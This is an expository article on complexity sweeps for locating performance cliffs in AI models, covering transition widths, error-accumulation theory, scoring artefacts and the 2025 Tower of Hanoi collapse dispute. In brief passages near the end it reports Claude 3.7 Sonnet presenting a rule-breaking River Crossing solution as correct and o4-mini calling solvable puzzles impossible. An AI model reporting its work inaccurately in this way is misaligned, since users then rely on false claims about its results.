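# Complexity sweeps for locating performance cliffs in AI models and agents

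## What a complexity sweep is and what counts as a cliff

A complexity sweep tests an AI system on one task at increasing levels of difficulty, keeps everything else about the task fixed, and records the system's performance at each level. Evaluators run sweeps to find where a system stops being reliable, and how suddenly. The practice has no settled name. Fuqua (2025), in *Reasoning Works… Until Complexity Bites*, a blog post for companies that deploy AI, recommends "complexity-sweep testing", but researchers more often call it a scan, difficulty scaling, controlled load or controlled complexity.

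Most sweeps test language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before its final answer. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for long inputs, classifies a model as a reasoning model if its officially recommended setting produces this intermediate work. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It issues a command or clicks a button, receives the result, and uses it to produce the next action, often for dozens of steps.

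### One puzzle at ten levels

The Tower of Hanoi makes a convenient example. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a halfway house, one disk at a time and never a larger disk onto a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work while the rules stay the same. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this puzzle among others on the reasoning models of that year, with 25 attempts per model at each level. Suppose an evaluator does the same with a single model and gets these (invented) results:

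| Disks | Fewest moves | Solved, out of 25 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 25 | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 25 | 100% |
| 4 | 15 | 25 | 100% |
| 5 | 31 | 25 | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 24 | 96% |
| 7 | 127 | 20 | 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 10 | 40% |
| 9 | 511 | 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0 | 0% |

The number of disks is the difficulty parameter, the quantity that the evaluator raises, and each row is a level. The evaluator repeats each level because a single attempt would mislead. Princeton's *Key Findings* on the reliability of AI agents reports that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently. Even 25 attempts leave a lot of noise. At a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 10 percentage points with 25 attempts and 3.5 points with 200, the default number per level in Raju and Netrapalli's *A model of errors in transformers* (2026).

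The average over the whole table is 72%. A model that solved 18 out of 25 puzzles at every level would have the same average, but the two would suit different uses, because the first is dependable up to five or six disks and useless at nine, while the second is mediocre at every level. The average also depends on which levels are included. Without the last two rows, the first model's average would be just under 90%. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes benchmarks in general on the same grounds, arguing that the difficulty of a fixed set of problems depends on which problems its compilers collected, and that a total score hides how difficulty affects the result.

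Which model is better, and by how much, also depends on the level of complexity at which they are compared. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a coding test on which GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve 49% and 48% of the tasks when they work on one at a time, but 43% and 34.5% when they have to switch between unfinished tasks. On another benchmark, the gap between the strongest and the weakest of seven models shrinks from about 31 points to 8 when the tasks get harder.

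A sweep needs levels on both sides of the drop in accuracy. *XLGoBench* (2026), which tests whether models do the same algorithmic task equally well in different languages, sets its levels so that accuracy in English falls from perfect at the lowest level to zero at the highest. Each level has 50 randomly generated questions per language.

### The place and the width of the fall

Two numbers summarise the table. The half-success level is the level at which the system succeeds half the time. It lies here between seven disks and eight, and a straight line between the two rows puts it at 7.75. The transition width is the distance between the level where accuracy last stands at 80% ($L_{80}$) and the level where it first falls to 20% or lower ($L_{20}$), divided by the half-success level ($L_{50}$):

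$$w = \frac{L_{20} - L_{80}}{L_{50}}$$

For the invented model that is $(9-7)/7.75$, or about 0.26. The division lets us compare a model that fails at 30 items with one that fails at 300.

A cliff is a fall from high to low accuracy over a transition width much narrower than the ordinary accumulation of errors would give. In the simplest model of ordinary accumulation, the system gets each of a task's $L$ steps right with probability $p$, independently of the others, so it solves the task with probability $p^L$. Whatever the value of $p$, accuracy falls to 80% at 0.32 times the half-success level and to 20% at 2.32 times, so the transition width is always 2. This is only a useful reference point, because correlated errors give other widths and nobody has set a threshold for "much narrower".

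It also shows that whether the same data seem to contain a cliff can depend on the scale. The invented model has a width of 0.26 when complexity is measured in disks, which looks like a cliff. In moves, seven and nine disks become 127 and 511, the half-success level is about 223, and the width is 1.7, which is not far from what a constant error rate per move would produce.

In counting tasks, performance falls over a narrow range even when the count rises one step at a time. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count the identical items in a row, adding one item each time. They scanned ten of the models five more times around the point of failure. Nine of the ten had a measurable transition width, with a median of about 0.1 and a range from 0.05 to 0.43.

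### Gradual decline, steep decline and jumps

Accuracy can decline gradually, without a sharp drop at any level. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026), five models from 2024 and 2025 had to work out whom a chain of personal relations refers to. Their average accuracy was 93.0% at complexity 3, 88.2% at 4, 86.0% at 5 and 82.4% at 6. Accuracy may fall more steeply at higher levels, but the tests stopped at 6.

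A steep decline can also be smooth. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) generates arithmetic problems with a controllable number of operations. For most of the 18 models tested in early 2025, accuracy followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near 100%, bends, drops quickly and flattens out near zero. The fit was very close on the medium-difficulty problems ($R^2$ above 0.98). *seqBench* (2025), whose tasks require a known number of sequential steps, has a section on "universal performance collapse", but the curve fitted there is the exponential $\exp(-L/L_0)$. This is the same as the constant-error curve and has a width of exactly 2. The value of $L_0$, the path length at which success has dropped to about 37%, ranged from 1.6 steps for Llama-3.2-3B to 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models fail at very different path lengths, but none of these exponential declines is a cliff in the sense used above.

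In a jump, accuracy would go from high to low with no values in between. A hard limit on reply length would cause one, because the model would succeed at every level whose answer fits within the limit and fail at the rest. Such a jump is an artefact, meaning it comes from how the test was built or scored and not from the system.

Performance curves can differ in shape between models on the same test. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes results from IFScale, a 2025 benchmark that puts between 10 and 500 instructions into one prompt. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a critical number of instructions and then got worse quickly, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly, and GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially. The rate of decline can also change within a single curve. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026)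 tested prompts that each contained many separate items to process. Success rates fell gradually at first, dropped noticeably above 200 items and came close to zero beyond 1,000.

A sweep with discrete levels cannot show a jump directly. Tower of Hanoi, for example, cannot be tested between eight and nine disks, and a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. An evaluator can show at most that success drops more between neighbouring levels than a well-fitting smooth curve predicts, by more than sampling noise would explain. Dai and Fan's estimate uses one success rate below the boundary and another above it, but they state that they are not claiming the underlying rate is a step.

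Other definitions assume the break that they are meant to find. Utsho and colleagues place the "collapse threshold" at the level where accuracy falls most steeply,

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda} \left| \frac{d\,\mathrm{Acc}(\lambda)}{d\lambda} \right|,$$

where $\lambda$ is the difficulty parameter. But the gentlest decline has a steepest point too, so the formula can locate a break and cannot tell anyone whether there is one. With only two levels even the location is out of reach. *REASONING GYM* (2025) has a section on a "difficulty cliff" that rests on a comparison of easy settings with hard ones. The drops were large (71.9% on code for o3-mini, a model from early 2025), but two points lie on a straight line as comfortably as on a cliff.

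*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested prompts containing 1, 3, 5, 8, 12, 16 or 20 instructions, such as "output valid JSON" or "at most 50 words", and compared linear, exponential and sigmoid fits to the results. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, followed 85% of the instructions in stacks of five and 26% in stacks of sixteen. A sigmoid fitted best for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the performance of Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from 2025, declined from the start. The curves were straighter on coding tasks, so the shape depends on both the model and the task. Despite its title, the paper describes the decline as smooth but non-linear.

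Their design also shows how hard it is to increase one source of difficulty without increasing others. They drew the stacks at random from 22 instructions, and 15 of the 231 possible pairs are logically incompatible (for example, valid JSON cannot contain markdown headings). A stack of 20 contains about 12 of those 15 pairs on average, while most small stacks contain none. Even a perfect system would therefore show part of the fall.

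### First error, pass mark and lasting break

The level at which a system "breaks" can mean the level of its first wrong answer, the first level where its score falls below some pass mark, or the level after which its performance stays low, and these can be far apart.

The first wrong answer is the worst guide to where a cliff lies. In 284 of Dai and Fan's 296 measurements, the model gave exact answers again at some greater length, so the first error was usually an isolated slip. Its position also depends on how many questions the evaluator asks, since more questions mean more chances for an early slip. When Dai and Fan kept only every fifth length from their data, the first error moved up by a median of 4 lengths and a mean of 12, while the fitted boundary moved down by a median of only 2.

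A pass mark is more stable, though the result depends on the mark. The invented model falls below 90% at seven disks and below 50% at eight. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a study of how well models count objects in images, an 80% mark gave ranges of 3 dots for Grok 4.20 and 7 for GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model. The two strongest Gemini models were still at or near the mark at 60 dots, where the original test ended. Their results are censored, meaning that the sweep stopped before the break and gives only a lower bound on the range. Kutomanov first defined capacity at 95% correct and later moved the mark to 50%. Requests with the same nominal load vary in difficulty, and the amount of variation changes with the load. The load at which this variation is evaluated affects a capacity defined at 95% but not one defined at 50%.

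Even when accuracy falls well below the mark at one level, it may recover at a higher one. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports that people reading plausible sentences with clauses nested inside one another had accuracies of 83%, 67% and 39% at the first three levels of nesting, then 72% at the fourth. An evaluator who stopped at the first level under 50% would have wrongly put the limit at three. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5-32B, a 2024 model whose accuracy at counting the words in short lists fell to between 0% and 25% at odd lengths. An evaluator who tested only odd lengths could have mistaken this for a permanent failure. To establish a lasting break, an evaluator has to test several levels beyond the first bad one and find low accuracy at all of them.

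### Accuracy, explanation length and recovery time

Accuracy shows where performance falls and over what range of complexity, but not why. Explanation length and recovery time could help identify the cause. Data on these two measures come mostly from separate studies, and no published sweep appears to record them and accuracy on the same runs.

Explanation length is the amount of text a model writes to work out or justify an answer. For reasoning models, evaluators usually count reasoning tokens, the text produced before the final answer. Shojaee and colleagues recorded these alongside accuracy. They found that the reasoning models of 2025 wrote more as the puzzles grew, then less near the point where accuracy collapsed, although they were far from their token limit. Accuracy alone could not have shown whether a model reached its token limit or stopped early. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*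 (2025) also reports both success rates and token counts for each number of disks.

Recovery time is the number of steps, tokens or seconds between the start of an error and the point where its effect has been removed. It matters most for agents, which can often undo what they have done. In principle, it could give an early warning. An agent that still finishes every task may be close to its limit if it needs ten steps to repair an error that it used to repair in two. The existing figures do not yet test this. *When to Intervene?* (2026), which covers agents built on Claude 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 (both from 2025) among others, reports a median recovery of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, with the longest recoveries taking 78 and 48 steps. These medians pool different tasks instead of following one task as its complexity increases, and they exclude errors that the agent never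 repairs.

Two studies come closer to a sweep of recovery. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) has 2,250 test cases of error recovery for computer-use agents, at six "takeover depths" from 0 to 25. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), agents faced disruptions that grew from light to heavy. They relied on their own resources at first, then increasingly on people to finish the task. The agents stated limits of their own capability in 2 of 120 assessments under light challenge and 62 of 120 under heavy challenge.

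## Theory of how ordinary errors produce a steep fall

A system that makes occasional errors at a steady rate will fail almost every task that is long enough. This simple case is the baseline for judging a sweep.

### A constant error rate

With independent errors and a constant chance $p$ of getting each step right, the success rate on a task of $n$ steps is

$$A(n) = p^n.$$

Setting this equal to some rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the length at which success has fallen to $s$:

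$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

In the transition width $p$ cancels out, which is why the width is always 2:

$$w = \frac{n_{0.2} - n_{0.8}}{n_{0.5}} = \frac{\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 2} = 2.$$

Systems with different error rates per step therefore have the same success curve, stretched over different numbers of steps. Success falls to 50% at about 69 steps when accuracy per step is 99%, and at about 693 steps when it is 99.9%.

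In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula for $n_s$ to argue that tiny gains in per-step accuracy can produce large gains in the length of task a model can finish. They had models look up numbers in a list and add them, and searched for the longest sum that each model got right at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to per-step accuracies of 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%, which would be hard to distinguish by testing single steps.

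Under this model, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate, which gives a quick way to check it against data. A system that solves 90% of tasks at 50 steps should solve 81% at 100 and 66% at 200. If it does much worse than that, its per-step error rate is rising with length.

Some published curves seem to follow the baseline. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) increases the depth of a reasoning task while holding its semantic content fixed. In two of its three domains, the accuracy of frontier models followed $p^n$, with $p$ between 0.92 and 0.99. At 50 steps, that range of $p$ gives accuracies from 1.5% to 61%. But each data point comes from 40 trials, so the standard error near 50% accuracy is about 8 percentage points, and a moderately steeper curve could easily be mistaken for an exponential one.

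### The same errors counted in disks

A hypothetical model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.999, however long the puzzle is, and never recovers from a mistake. The table gives its expected results under three scoring methods.

| Disks | Moves | Whole solution right | Positions right, on average | Single moves right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
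| 8 | 255 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.999 |
| 9 | 511 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.999 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.999 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.999 |

In the third column, the model is equally reliable at every move, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate. On a plot against disks, the success rate therefore seems to collapse between eight and twelve. It declines gradually when plotted against moves instead, passing 80% at 223 moves, 50% at 693 and 20% at 1,609.

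The transition width is 2 when measured in moves and about 0.30 when measured in disks. The width in disks also depends on the model's accuracy per move, $p$. For any $p$, the 20% point lies at 7.2 times as many moves as the 80% point, or about 2.85 more disks. A better model has a higher half-success level, so those 2.85 disks are a smaller fraction of it and the failure looks more sudden on the disk scale. With an accuracy of 0.999999 per move, half-success comes at 19.4 disks and the width shrinks to 0.15.

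Raju and Netrapalli avoid the problem by keeping the puzzle at ten disks and asking only for the first $c$ moves, so their difficulty parameter is the number of steps. The calculation cannot settle the empirical dispute over whether constant errors explain what real models did on the puzzle in 2025.

### All-or-nothing scoring

The columns of the table differ only in the scoring rule. The best-known argument about such rules comes from a debate on model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps in ability came from the researchers' choice of metric.

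In their account, the chance $p$ of getting one token right improves smoothly as models grow. If the correct answer has $L$ tokens and only an exact match counts, the score is roughly $p^L$, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. Token edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. It is roughly $L(1-p)$, so it changes about as smoothly as $p$ does.

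Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family, whose models date from 2022 or earlier, with multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped with model size, but the edit distance of the same outputs improved smoothly. Testing with more questions showed that the small models scored above chance even on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. The team also produced jumps in image classifiers by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly. They did not claim that real emergent abilities are impossible.

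This argument is about increasingly large models on a fixed task, whereas a sweep gives a fixed model increasingly hard tasks. Part of the argument also applies to sweeps. In the GPT-3 outputs, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, though only over lengths of one to five. Exact scoring therefore explains how a model can get nearly every step right and still score close to zero on long tasks.

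All-or-nothing scoring of independent errors can explain a cliff on a logarithmic scale, but not on a scale of steps. On a scale of steps it produces a geometric fall, which has a width of 2, and never anything narrower. Schaeffer and colleagues plot model size logarithmically, and the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi is in effect the logarithm of the number of moves, so the two plots show mirror images of the same S-curve.

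Their point about sample size also applies here. At 12 disks the invented model still succeeds 1.7% of the time, but an evaluator who runs 25 attempts at that size would see no successes in about two sweeps out of three, and might report that the ability had vanished.

Partial credit does not always remove the steep fall. The fourth column of the table shows the percentage of positions along the way that are correct, and it falls to 24% because one wrong move makes every later position wrong. Only the last column, where each move is scored from the position it started from, stays flat. Sinha and colleagues score their running sums this way, marking an update as correct if it follows from the previous total, even if that total was wrong. All-or-nothing scoring can still be the right choice for a user who needs the whole solution, since 4,091 correct moves out of 4,095 may be useless to them.

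### Error rates that rise with length

The argument so far assumes a constant error rate. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, using five models from 2025 without tools. The tasks repeat one small operation $N$ times: shifting each letter of a string one place in the alphabet, adding two $N$-digit numbers, or multiplying strings of Pauli operators (symbols from quantum mechanics with a small multiplication table) while keeping track of an overall factor. An answer counted as correct only if every part of it was right.

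The constant-error model fitted badly on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for longer than $p^n$ allows and then dropped faster. Hou and colleagues describe the curves with

$$A(N) = \exp\left(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}\right),$$

where $\beta_0$ is the error rate at the start and $\alpha$ is the factor by which the rate grows with each unit of length. If $\alpha = 1$ this is the constant-error model again. The fitted values of $\alpha$ lie between 1.003 and 1.10, which sounds harmless, but at 1.01 an extra hundred steps multiply the error rate by 2.7.

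The evidence for this particular formula is weak. Three other two-parameter curves fitted about as well, and one of them, a stretched exponential, fitted best in 14 of the 19 cases. The choice of curve changed the half-success lengths by at most 15%. The transition widths ranged from 0.61 to 1.55. All of them are below 2, so errors accumulate faster than the baseline predicts. But these widths are still far above the values of around 0.1 that Dai and Fan measured in counting tasks.

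Each prompt contained ten problems, so strings of 100 letters required replies of about 1,000 letters. Some of the rise in the error rate may therefore come from the length of the whole reply rather than of each problem.

Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not depend on curve fitting, in which the models split a long Pauli problem into $k$ parts, solved each part separately and joined the results. With a constant error rate, splitting would not help, because $(p^{n/k})^k = p^n$. But for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the half-success length rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash made so many mistakes joining the parts that, under the strict scoring, its curve lost the initial stretch of high accuracy.

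Hou and colleagues offer a model of why the error rate rises, but they say the mechanism remains open. In the model, which is borrowed from the physics of magnets, right and wrong positions influence one another at random. It produces a cliff only if these influences stay equally strong as the sequence grows, which they assume but do not derive.

### Small errors that add up to a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli propose a more specific cause. A transformer, the design behind current language models, uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the earlier tokens when it produces a new one. Adding two long numbers requires attention to only a few digits at a time, but they suppose the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. This introduces a small error into the internal vector from which the model picks the next token. The error grows with the length of the task, and once it exceeds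 a threshold, the model picks a wrong token.

They treat the largest such error in an answer as a vector with $q$ random components, each normally distributed with a variance that grows as the square of the complexity $c$. Accuracy is the probability that the vector stays shorter than the threshold:

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right), \qquad \gamma(x,y) = \int_0^y t^{x-1}e^{-t}\,dt.$$

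Here $\Gamma(x)$ is the same integral taken to infinity, $r$ is a noise rate per token, and $q$ is roughly the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For $q = 2$ the formula reduces to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$, which is almost exactly 1 for short tasks and falls off as $1/(rc^2)$ for long ones. In general the tail falls as $c^{-q}$. (The main text of the paper has $-2q$ as the exponent, but the derivation in its appendix gives $-q$.)

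The width of the fall depends only on $q$. When an error vector has many components, its length is nearly the same from one problem to the next, so almost all problems of a given type cross the threshold at about the same complexity. With one component, the length varies a lot, so the failures are spread over a wider range of complexity. On a task that applies a chain of simple linear formulas to a number, the fitted values of $q$ were 13.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek R1 and 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. The formula then gives transition widths of about 0.33, 0.86 and 2.1. The same theory of accumulating noise can therefore account for a near-cliff in one model and a gradual decline in another, without assuming a collapse of reasoning in either.

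The formula fits well on nearly all of the eight tasks, which were tested with about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely on plain addition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were erratic, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt made it follow a fixed procedure, its accuracy fit the formula. In the Tower of Hanoi task, accuracy fell as predicted even though the prompt supplied the algorithm, and Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence against a failure of reasoning. *XLGoBench*, which Raju co-wrote, fits the same equation to four newer models on five puzzles with $R^2$ above 0.97.

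A good fit is weak evidence of the cause. Raju and Netrapalli get equally good fits if the variance grows in proportion to $c$ instead of $c^2$, and the four competing curves of Hou and colleagues are also hard to tell apart. Changing the prompt is a better test. If models fail because they confuse similar tokens, labelling the tokens should help. When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that each digit carried its own power of $x$, Flash multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a plain prompt. But this prompt also changes the method of calculation, so it does not test attention alone. Other results also suggest that similar tokens cause errors. All three models did worse at adding binary numbers than decimal ones. In the letter-shifting task of Hou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell to half at 12 letters with an alphabet of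 four and at 21 with an alphabet of thirteen, although a full alphabet of 26 gave no further improvement.

### A model's own earlier mistakes

Making one mistake may also make a model more likely to make others. In the main experiment of Sinha and colleagues, a model receives one word per turn, looks up its number in a list and adds it to a running total. The prompt supplies both the list and the plan, so the model can fail only in execution. Without intermediate reasoning, most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, from 2025, were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. (The first turn is a little easier than the rest because the total starts at zero.) Accuracy on individual turns also declined over the run.

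To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone does some harm. It fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

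Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that reasoning models, too, are less likely to get an item right after getting more of the earlier items wrong. The two findings are compatible because the 2026 result is a correlation, and a hard problem will produce both early and late errors even if the early errors don't cause the late ones. Sinha and colleagues ruled out problem difficulty as an explanation by inserting the errors themselves, but they tested only one family of reasoning models on one task, and the history did not include the models' earlier reasoning.

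Self-conditioning cannot, however, steepen a curve that counts only flawless runs. The chance of a flawless run is

$$A(n) = h_1 h_2 \cdots h_n,$$

where $h_k$ is the chance of getting step $k$ right when all the previous steps were right. Every factor assumes a clean history. What the model does after its first mistake makes no difference to this score, because the run has already failed. It does matter for partial credit, and for agents that might otherwise repair an error and still finish. An evaluator who sees accuracy per step falling with length should therefore check whether it also falls in runs that have been correct up to that point. If it does not, the decline comes from the aftermath of errors, and flawless runs are not getting harder to continue.

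### Averages that hide a cliff

Pooling results from different tasks distorts the picture in the opposite direction, making steep falls look gradual. Hou and colleagues' half-success lengths for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 12, 17, 21 and 19 letters for the four alphabets, 89 for Pauli strings under strict scoring and 344 digits for addition. If the model solved every problem up to those lengths and none beyond them, each task would show a perfect cliff. But the average over the six tasks would be 83% at length 17, 50% at 20, 33% from 22 to 89 and 17% from 90 to 344. The transition width of that average would be about 3.6, wider than the baseline for constant errors.

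The same thing happens within a single task if some problems at a given level are harder than others. A mixture of problems with different constant error rates always has a width of at least 2, because problems with high error rates fail early and those with low error rates lengthen the curve's tail. The widths below 2 in the 19 curves of Hou and colleagues therefore cannot come from such a mixture.

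Averaging over problems can even produce exactly the same curve as a constant error rate. If each problem has a sharp breaking point, and these points follow an exponential distribution with mean $L_0$, the pooled accuracy is $e^{-n/L_0}$. A good exponential fit therefore does not prove that errors are independent or that there are no cliffs. Repeated attempts at the same problems would help to separate the two cases. At the level where overall accuracy is 50%, independent errors at one common rate would lead each problem to succeed on about half of its attempts, while sharp breaking points would lead half of the problems to succeed every time and the other half to fail every time.

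## Puzzle experiments and the dispute over the 2025 collapse

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that the reasoning models of the time had a "complete accuracy collapse" once a puzzle passed a certain size. The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the result. Critics replied within the month that the collapse was an artefact of the test. The accuracy figures in the dispute all come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

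### The design of the Apple study

The team turned to puzzles because they did not trust mathematics benchmarks. They had compared models with and without reasoning on competition problems, allowing both the same number of tokens. Both did about equally well on MATH-500, but the reasoning models scored higher on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and led by a wider margin on the 2025 AIME. The wider gap could mean either that the newer problems were harder or that the older ones had leaked into the training data. People scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one while the models scored lower, which suggests a leak.

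The evaluator can set a puzzle's size and state all its rules in the prompt. The team used Tower of Hanoi and three others. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colours, and the player has to swap the two sides by sliding checkers forward or jumping them over a single checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for puzzles with two or three pairs and three people for larger ones. In Blocks World, the player has to interleave two stacks of blocks into one, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

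| Puzzle | Difficulty parameter | Fewest moves | Where accuracy reached about zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | $n$ disks | $2^n - 1$ | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | $n$ checkers of each colour | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | $n$ pairs | roughly linear in $n$ | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | $n$ blocks | roughly linear in $n$ | 30 blocks |

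The last column is approximate because the level differed between models.

Each model had to write out a complete list of moves. A simulator then checked the moves in order and recorded the first illegal one. An answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, but it did not have to be the shortest solution. The team took 25 samples per model at each level, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per sample, and discarded answers that did not follow the requested format.

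The main comparison tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 against its non-reasoning counterpart V3. The team chose these models because it could read their reasoning. It also measured the accuracy of o3-mini at two settings and of a smaller model derived from R1.

### Three regimes

Reasoning uses many tokens, so the team also compared the models at equal token budgets. A model without reasoning could make several attempts with the tokens a reasoning model used for one, and a puzzle counted as solved if any of those attempts succeeded. The results still fell into three regimes. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models also began to write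 less near the point of collapse.

R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk towers and none of the nine-disk towers. The 18.2% cannot be a share of 25 samples, because it is not a multiple of 4%. Four successes out of 22 would give 18.2%, which suggests that the format filter had removed some answers.

### What a supplied algorithm changed

In a second experiment, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. For Tower of Hanoi, this was the standard recursive procedure, which moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others on top of it. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at roughly the same level of complexity. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, since discovering a solution should take much more computation than following one.

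They got the same result for Checker Jumping and offer this as evidence that the finding is not specific to a famous puzzle. But the pseudocode for Checker Jumping is a search procedure that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still has to find the solution. Only the Hanoi prompt comes close to testing pure execution, and even there the model has to track nested calls as many levels deep as there are disks.

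### Where the first wrong move came

The simulator's record of first errors is in some ways more informative than the accuracy scores. The first wrong move typically came after about 100 correct moves at ten disks and after 40 or 50 at eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves at ten disks but made its first error before move 50 at twelve.

This is odd, because the shortest solution for twelve disks starts with the complete solution for ten, which starts with the complete solution for eight. A model that used one procedure for all three puzzles would write the same first 255 moves each time.

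Chance could explain part of the difference. If a model has a 1% chance of error on each move, its first error comes around move 100 on average, but within the first 50 moves in 39% of attempts. Averages over 25 attempts would vary much less, so a gap that persisted in them would mean that puzzle size affects the model's accuracy even on moves that are identical in the large and small versions.

Models failed differently on River Crossing. With three pairs, the first illegal move came as early as the fourth of 11 moves, too early to result from errors accumulating over a long solution. In one reasoning trace in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails with only two pairs. It rejects several legal positions as violations, then overlooks a real violation and presents the result as correct. The prompt included a valid two-pair solution as an example of the answer format.

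The team suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so were rare in the models' training data. They also warn against comparing levels between puzzles. The same models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that need about 100 moves but failed on other puzzles that need about ten.

### The best-known reply

The reply that spread furthest was a short comment by Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Alex Lawsen had the idea and ran the experiments, and the language model Claude Opus did most of the writing. He later said the comment was a joke full of errors and never meant as a genuine rebuttal, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen as saying he learned why people had taken it seriously when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly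 see submissions of about that quality.

His admission was public by mid-June 2025, but some researchers continued to treat the comment as serious work. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published in July, names Lawsen as the leader of the models' defenders. Shin (2025) had discussed the comment in a machine-learning journal club as the work of Anthropic researchers. Shin published a correction in November but added that the satire raised legitimate concerns about method. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, dismissed the comment as an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

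Most of Lawsen's objections can be checked without relying on him. His one experiment, on writing programs, is the exception.

### Unsolvable crossings

With a boat for three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs. The original Apple study included these unsolvable puzzles and scored the models as failing them. Lawsen is right about this, and the result had been published by 2018.

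He adds that the models lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but he gives no examples. A model may call a puzzle impossible only because it failed to solve it. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, found that o4-mini sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles "logically impossible".

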